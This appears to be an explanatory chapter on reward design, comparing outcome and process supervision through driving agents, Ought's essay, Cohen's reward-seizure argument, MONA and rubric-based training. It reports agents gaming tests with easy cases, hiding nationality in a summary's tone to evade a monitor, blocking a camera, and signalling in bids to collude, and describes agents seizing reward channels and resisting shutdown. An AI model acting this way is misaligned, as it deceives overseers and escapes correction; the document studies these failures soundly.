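| Rule-based planner (PDM-Closed) | 24.0 | 63.7 |
| Agent with the simple reward | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Combination of the two | 48.5 | 65.8 |

The rule-based planner can't change lanes and often got stuck in the difficult scenes, where the trained agent kept going. In ordinary driving, the rule-based planner did well enough and gave a smoother ride. In a separate nuPlan test, an agent trained by self-play scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner. We would expect this gap when the reward for success leaves out comfort.

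The combined planner follows the rules as long as they produce a workable plan. When every plan they produce would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, it considers the actions the trained agent prefers. The planner can therefore use the designer's knowledge of good driving in routine situations without limiting what the agent can learn to do in difficult ones.

### Rules of the road that nobody rewarded

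A reward for success covers only the parts of success that the designer has written down. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line extended only across the lane entering the junction. Their agent sometimes steered into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and continued through the red light without a penalty.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this loophole. Most of the others were counted because CARLA's definition also includes cases where the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. GIGAFLOW's agent rarely ran red lights, although they believe its reward for traffic lights was very similar, and they don't know what explains the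 difference.

Stop signs caused a different problem because the reward didn't cover them. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, and the designers didn't want cars to stop at every yield sign. The agent therefore had no reason to stop at an empty junction, although it did have a reason to avoid collisions. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

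They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the agent changed who gave way in only one encounter. One likely reason is that the same policy drove all the cars in training, so they could avoid each other with any convention they shared, whether or not it matched the law. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

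The agent was just as inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front in 15%. A reward that counts only collisions gives all of these the same score if nobody gets hit.

The cars did learn to follow some rules without a specific reward. In 127 of 128 tests, a car that started in the wrong lane for its turn moved to the correct lane first, although it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning left. The training program had placed the waypoints along legal connections between lanes, which may have encouraged cars to use the correct lane.

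More training might improve some of these habits, but it can't give the agent a reason to stop at an empty junction if stopping only delays its reward. Sisask and colleagues expect that some traffic rules will need explicit rewards or human examples. For instance, a designer could penalise a car for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Giving way is harder to reward, because the researchers haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded at a stop line. They suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers, who already know when to give way.

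## Is it safer to supervise behaviour or to reward outcomes?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, recommend rewarding behaviour, contrary to the textbook advice. They worry that an agent rewarded for results may achieve them by means nobody foresaw. An agent rewarded only for steps its supervisor approves has less reason to go beyond what the supervisor understands. But this protection works only if the agent also ignores later rewards, and rewarding only approved steps stops the agent from learning good strategies that the supervisor wouldn't recognise. The agent can also still exploit mistakes in the supervisor's judgement, as language models often do.

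### Trusting the plan instead of the result

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, contrasts two reasons for trusting a piece of work. People can trust it because similar work has turned out well, or because they understand why each step is right. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to work for the second reason, because they understood the plan its deployment followed. Outcome supervision trains a system on how well its results turn out, while process supervision trains it on whether its steps make sense.

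Ought's main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer defines the question, searches for papers, discards those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combines the rest. A supervisor can check each of these steps without finding out whether the supplements helped.

Some tasks, such as governing AI or forecasting a policy's effects over decades, produce results too late to train on. Ought expects outcome training to work best where feedback is quick, as in keeping people watching videos, so AI would improve at holding attention faster than at giving long-term advice.

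The essay also argues that supervising behaviour is safer. People can't write down everything they care about, so any measure of results partly rewards things that only seem good. For example, a business adviser trained on reported profits would earn reward for falsifying the accounts if nobody noticed. An adviser trained to propose plans that look good in advance to an honest supervisor would gain nothing by proposing fraud. Ought expects capable systems to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that becomes the easiest way to score well.

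Ought admits that developers have a strong incentive to train on outcomes. A developer who starts with a system of understandable parts can almost always improve a given metric by training all the parts together, but the parts then no longer make sense separately. This happened in both computer vision and language processing. Supervising process also requires splitting a long task into short ones that a person can judge, and Ought considers this splitting the fundamental problem.

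### Agents that plan far ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses an extreme version of the worry about gaming. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which choose the plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The main example is reinforcement learning agents with long horizons. Michael Cohen explained the paper's reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group.

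Cohen assumes an agent that understands the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever that is worthwhile. The agent learns what to do from a reward that reaches it through a physical channel, such as a camera or a keyboard. It can't rule out that taking over this channel would bring more reward than doing the task. It will test this if it can do so without giving up much, and it will probably seize control of the channel if it can.

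After that, the agent can lose reward only if somebody interrupts it. The chance of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent always gains a little by strengthening its defences. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes the result as a fortress around the agent's camera, which would take the energy people need to survive.

An agent with a longer horizon has more to gain from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent that controls its reward gets 1 point per step until somebody shuts it down, and it can reduce the risk of shutdown from 1 in 1,000 per step to 1 in 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.9999, this raises its expected return from about 909 to about 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gain is less than 0.002, and an agent that counts only its next reward gains nothing.

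Cohen has proposed an agent that maximises only the reward within the current episode and works with a person in a sealed room. The episode ends before the door opens, so the agent has no incentive to influence anything outside. He also considers imitating people much safer, because an imitator is about as capable as a human, however much computation goes into choosing its actions.

Cohen and colleagues want governments to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents that lack such limits, and to control the resources needed to build them. They don't expect safety tests to help, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it passes. Even a test that catches less perceptive agents would reveal little about an agent that recognises it.

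The argument doesn't apply to every agent that plans ahead. Cohen accepts that some would be harmless or even wonderful, but says nobody knows how to build them reliably. The argument also depends on the assumption that the agent chooses its actions to get reward, which critics dispute.

### Approval in place of foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a form of reinforcement learning without the long horizon. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, treats it as a new name for an older idea, which Holden Karnofsky took from Ought's essay and mainly from Paul Christiano. At each step, the agent maximises

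r = r_now + r_approval

Here r_now is the ordinary reward for the step, and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent ignores all rewards from later steps, as it would with a discount rate of 0. It can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For instance, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

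Scoring each step doesn't by itself stop an agent from gaming the reward. Roach's driving reward scores behaviour ten times a second, but the agent maximises the total over many steps, so it can gain by waiting at a green light for the next red one. An agent that maximised only its immediate reward would gain nothing from the next red light. Roach's reward therefore limits the agent to the designer's idea of good driving without the protection of a short horizon.

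The short horizon can also keep a MONA agent from recovering when the overseer is wrong. If the goal on the row of cells moves west and the overseer still approves of moves to the east, the agent keeps pushing against the east wall because it doesn't count the penalties for later steps. An ordinary agent could recover if a potential-based shaping reward contained the same mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the return a perfect agent could expect after the action. If the approval instead equals the return a human expert would get from that point, MONA does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert might turn right out of habit, although the trip would take her 15 minutes that way and only 12 if she turned left. An agent that imitated her would turn right, but a MONA agent given her estimates would turn left.

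### Easy tests, coded loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

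In one problem, the agent writes tests and then a program that checks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles with at least two equal sides, a program that always answers "True" passes them all. The agent then gets 0.1 for the tests and 1 for the program, or 1.1 in total. If it writes varied tests and its program passes 70% of them, it gets 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. An ordinary agent therefore gains 0.3 by making the tests easy. A MONA agent gains nothing by doing so, because both sets of tests earn 0.1 and the program's later score doesn't count toward the reward for writing them.

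Across ten training runs per method, agents given ordinary training wrote simple tests, earned high rewards and produced programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they acknowledge this probably affected what it learned. MONA also doesn't stop the agent from writing a program in the second step that just stores the expected answers.

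In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs, agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised them.

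The agents trained without MONA had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a summary that praised her low debt, while the summary for an English applicant who was otherwise identical warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced these agents' scores but left the MONA agents' scores about the same. The MONA agents did roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

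This experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring teaches agents to hide things. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agents still conveyed nationality only through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment is a grid where an agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. If the honest solution takes 10 steps, it returns 0.9, while a 30-step trick returns 1.7. Agents with a long horizon learned the trick, while the fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do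 the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without the trick.

A fourth environment gave no clear result. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained in the ordinary way to collude in a series of auctions, taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding signals in their bids, but ended up competing, as the MONA agents did.

### When the overseer looks at results

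The approval can't depend on what happened after the agent acted. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary in the loan task, the agent learned to influence that copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

They describe ways to approve an action, ranging from safer to riskier. In the most cautious, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. Predicting whether an action will help the agent is less restrictive, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made. Traders in a prediction market could judge still more plans, but they might bet on a secret code because it works. In the riskiest, the overseer lets the agent finish, observes the reward and approves the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

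The overseer also has to choose how much the agent may do in one step. In a long step, the agent can do harm the overseer misses, and MONA offers no protection within a step. Short steps are easier to judge, but the overseer then has to predict the effects of many small actions. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and they expect this limit to be severe for systems far more capable than people.

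The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems. It suggests that developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them. It presents MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow, or for special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### The supervisor's ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both helped develop modern reinforcement learning, make the opposite case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues, which they say puts an impenetrable ceiling on its performance.

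Silver and Sutton imagine training an agent on the reasoning of experts from the past. With experts from 5,000 years ago, the agent might explain physical events by spirits, and with experts from 300 years ago, it might use Newton's mechanics. An agent rewarded for those experts' approval would have kept to their theories. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

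Their alternative is a grounded reward, which measures the consequences of an action. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam results, and a health assistant's could combine heart rate, sleep and activity. People can still provide the reward. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good is giving grounded feedback, while an expert who approves the recipe beforehand is not.

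AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, is one of their examples. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further and uses no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by its investor Sequoia Capital.

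Farquhar and colleagues largely accept that there is a ceiling. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it, because the overseers would have disapproved. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so players could trust the result without understanding the move. When the reward may be wrong, a strange move with a high reward could be brilliant or could be exploiting the mistake.

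That is less of a problem if people can fix a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements the agent maximises. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did great harm. They concede that this doesn't guarantee alignment, that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

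Farquhar and colleagues point out that such repairs work only if somebody notices the bad behaviour, finds a change that removes it without ruining the agent, and replaces the agent before it does serious damage, and if the agent lets them. These assumptions are reasonable for a driving agent in a simulator, but Cohen's argument is about an agent for which they all fail.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

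In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that training language models on final answers to school mathematics problems produced about as many correct answers as training them on steps, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. A year later, Lightman and colleagues showed that feedback on steps can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. Lightman's team used this feedback to choose among finished solutions, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the scoring than training on the scores does.

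A process reward model is a model that scores each step. The textbook gives one version of the reward for a step as

r = log q

where q is the estimated probability that the step is correct. A step with q = 0.9 gets −0.105, so a five-step solution gets −0.53 in total and a ten-step solution of the same quality −1.05. If the rewards are simply added up, the model can therefore gain by writing fewer steps, whether or not this improves the reasoning. The textbook also warns that a model may learn to sound correct if the scorer rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones.

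*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more favourable to process reward models, rating them as harder to exploit than models that score only the final answer and describing them as a direct application of potential-based shaping. That description is accurate only if the score is used as a potential, such as the share of valid steps so far, and not as a bonus for every good step.

Several developers have found step rewards hard to use. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it gave three reasons for not relying on them: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, judging them accurately requires human labels that are hard to collect at scale, and using a model to score them invites reward hacking. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many step-reward designs across three model sizes and two datasets, and none gave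 a useful training signal. Even plausible step rewards differed greatly between linear algebra and logic. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites earlier evidence that process reward models, which score individual steps, often respond to superficial consistency rather than to how one step leads to the next.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent that edits video gets one reward for the result and another for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its choices. After the 30th update, the reward for habits kept rising while the reward for results fell. The researchers think the agent may have overused these habits and run out of the steps it needed to finish. A judge who ignores how many steps remain will approve too many inspections, because each one can look sensible by itself.

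Fading out the reward for habits between updates 20 and 30 helped. On three types of task, the agent scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on results alone. On the fourth, which requires precise cuts, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on results alone. Guidance on behaviour was therefore useful early in training, as some designers of driving rewards had found, but harmful when it was not removed later.

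Rewards for final answers can also be exploited. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that they encourage models to guess an answer and check whether it fits, instead of deriving it. A correct guess earns as much reward as a proof, and guessing is always better than giving up. The paper presents this as a conjecture because nobody has yet tested it by changing the reward in a controlled experiment.

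Some methods give credit only when both the process and the result pass. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a reward that gives credit for a correct answer only if every reasoning step is also correct. Posterior-GRPO, one of the methods in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), gives credit for the reasoning behind a program only if the program works. The model then gets no credit for plausible steps that lead to a wrong result, but it still gets credit for faulty steps if the checker accepts them and the result is correct.

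### Rubrics and the letter of the rule

Many language tasks have no single correct answer, so developers score responses with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second model judges which criteria a response meets. Although the judge looks at the finished response, a rubric is close to a target-behaviour reward because its author decides in advance what a good response contains.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was for including specific content, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. Adding sentences could therefore gain many points and rarely lost any. For example, a standard line about consulting a doctor could meet some of the safety criteria. After training, the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of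 prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. Responses had become more complete but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

The judge's own preferences also become part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random error. A judge that adds 0.1 to every response does no harm, because the ranking stays the same, but one that adds 0.1 for every extra paragraph teaches the model to write more paragraphs.

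*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks whether a model is tailoring its responses to the training judge by having that judge and a stronger one from another model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A widening gap between their scores suggests that it is, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge scores higher in general. The method tries to prevent the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

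These failures count against the general claim that supervising behaviour is harder to exploit. They count less against MONA, because padding an answer takes one step and MONA is meant to prevent only exploits that take several. But MONA depends on the overseer's approval, so it would also teach padding if the overseer approved of it.

### A reward is not yet a goal

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that an agent does not necessarily want what its reward measures, though both sides of this debate often write as if it does. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A trained agent may end up caring about something that accompanied reward in training, or it may have nothing resembling a single goal.

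Suppose an agent in the row of cells trains with the time penalty while the goal is always in the east. "Go to the goal" and "go east" produce identical behaviour and returns, so the reward can't favour one over the other. If the goal moves to the west after training, an agent that learned "go east" walks the wrong way, even though the reward was correct.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

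This objection weakens Cohen's argument by casting doubt on its assumption that the agent would think seizing its reward channel worthwhile. Cohen notes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He thinks capable reinforcement learners are less likely to refuse, because their training favours whatever finds reward in a complicated world.

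The objection is also a problem for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about what training rewards, which doesn't establish what goals the model will have. They acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might pursue a long-term exploit that its training never encouraged. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 warning that a model trained with a short horizon could still learn to plan and optimise internally.

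Steven Byrnes agrees that rewards and goals are different, but thinks researchers should study reward design far more. A tiny code change that gave the game-playing program AlphaZero +1 for losing instead of winning would make it very good at losing. Byrnes also points out that a penalty for misbehaviour is in practice a penalty for getting caught. He hopes studying how the human brain's reward system at least sometimes produces compassion will suggest better rewards for AI.

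In the discussion of Byrnes's essay *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a supporter of MONA replied that training reinforces secret power-seeking only if it brings reward within the training horizon, which is currently short. Byrnes worries that training for short-term reward could accidentally produce long-term desires. The supporter agreed that it could, and saw this as a reason to use MONA, but thought it justified saying only that scheming "might happen", not that the approach is doomed.

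### Where capability changes the answer

Some of these disagreements are factual, and researchers can already test them. They can measure whether a step reward improves results, as the video-editing experiment did, and how much performance MONA loses on realistic tasks with different kinds of approval. Farquhar and colleagues leave the question about MONA to future work, and their longest experiments used only a toy grid. Researchers can also test what a trained model pursues by separating things that always appeared together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

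Other disagreements depend on how the agent compares with its supervisor. If the supervisor knows more than the agent, approval hardly limits the agent, and the supervisor can probably catch its tricks. Either kind of reward may be safe enough, so a designer can choose the one that works better. As the agent overtakes the supervisor, approval rules out more good strategies, but the supervisor becomes less able to tell whether an unfamiliar strategy is good. Silver and Sutton emphasise the first effect, and Farquhar and colleagues emphasise the second.

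The supervisor may be much less capable than the designer. Roach's speed rule depends on a detector that misses pedestrians to the right of the car, whom any human driver would notice. An agent can become more capable than such a rule long before people would struggle to supervise it, so the supervisor's limits can be a problem in driving even where the danger Cohen describes is remote.

Experiments with today's agents can't settle what would happen with an agent that recognises tests and can resist correction. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build such agents until somebody can show that they are safe. Silver and Sutton agree that more safety research is needed, but they expect that agents that learn from consequences could notice human concern and change their behaviour.
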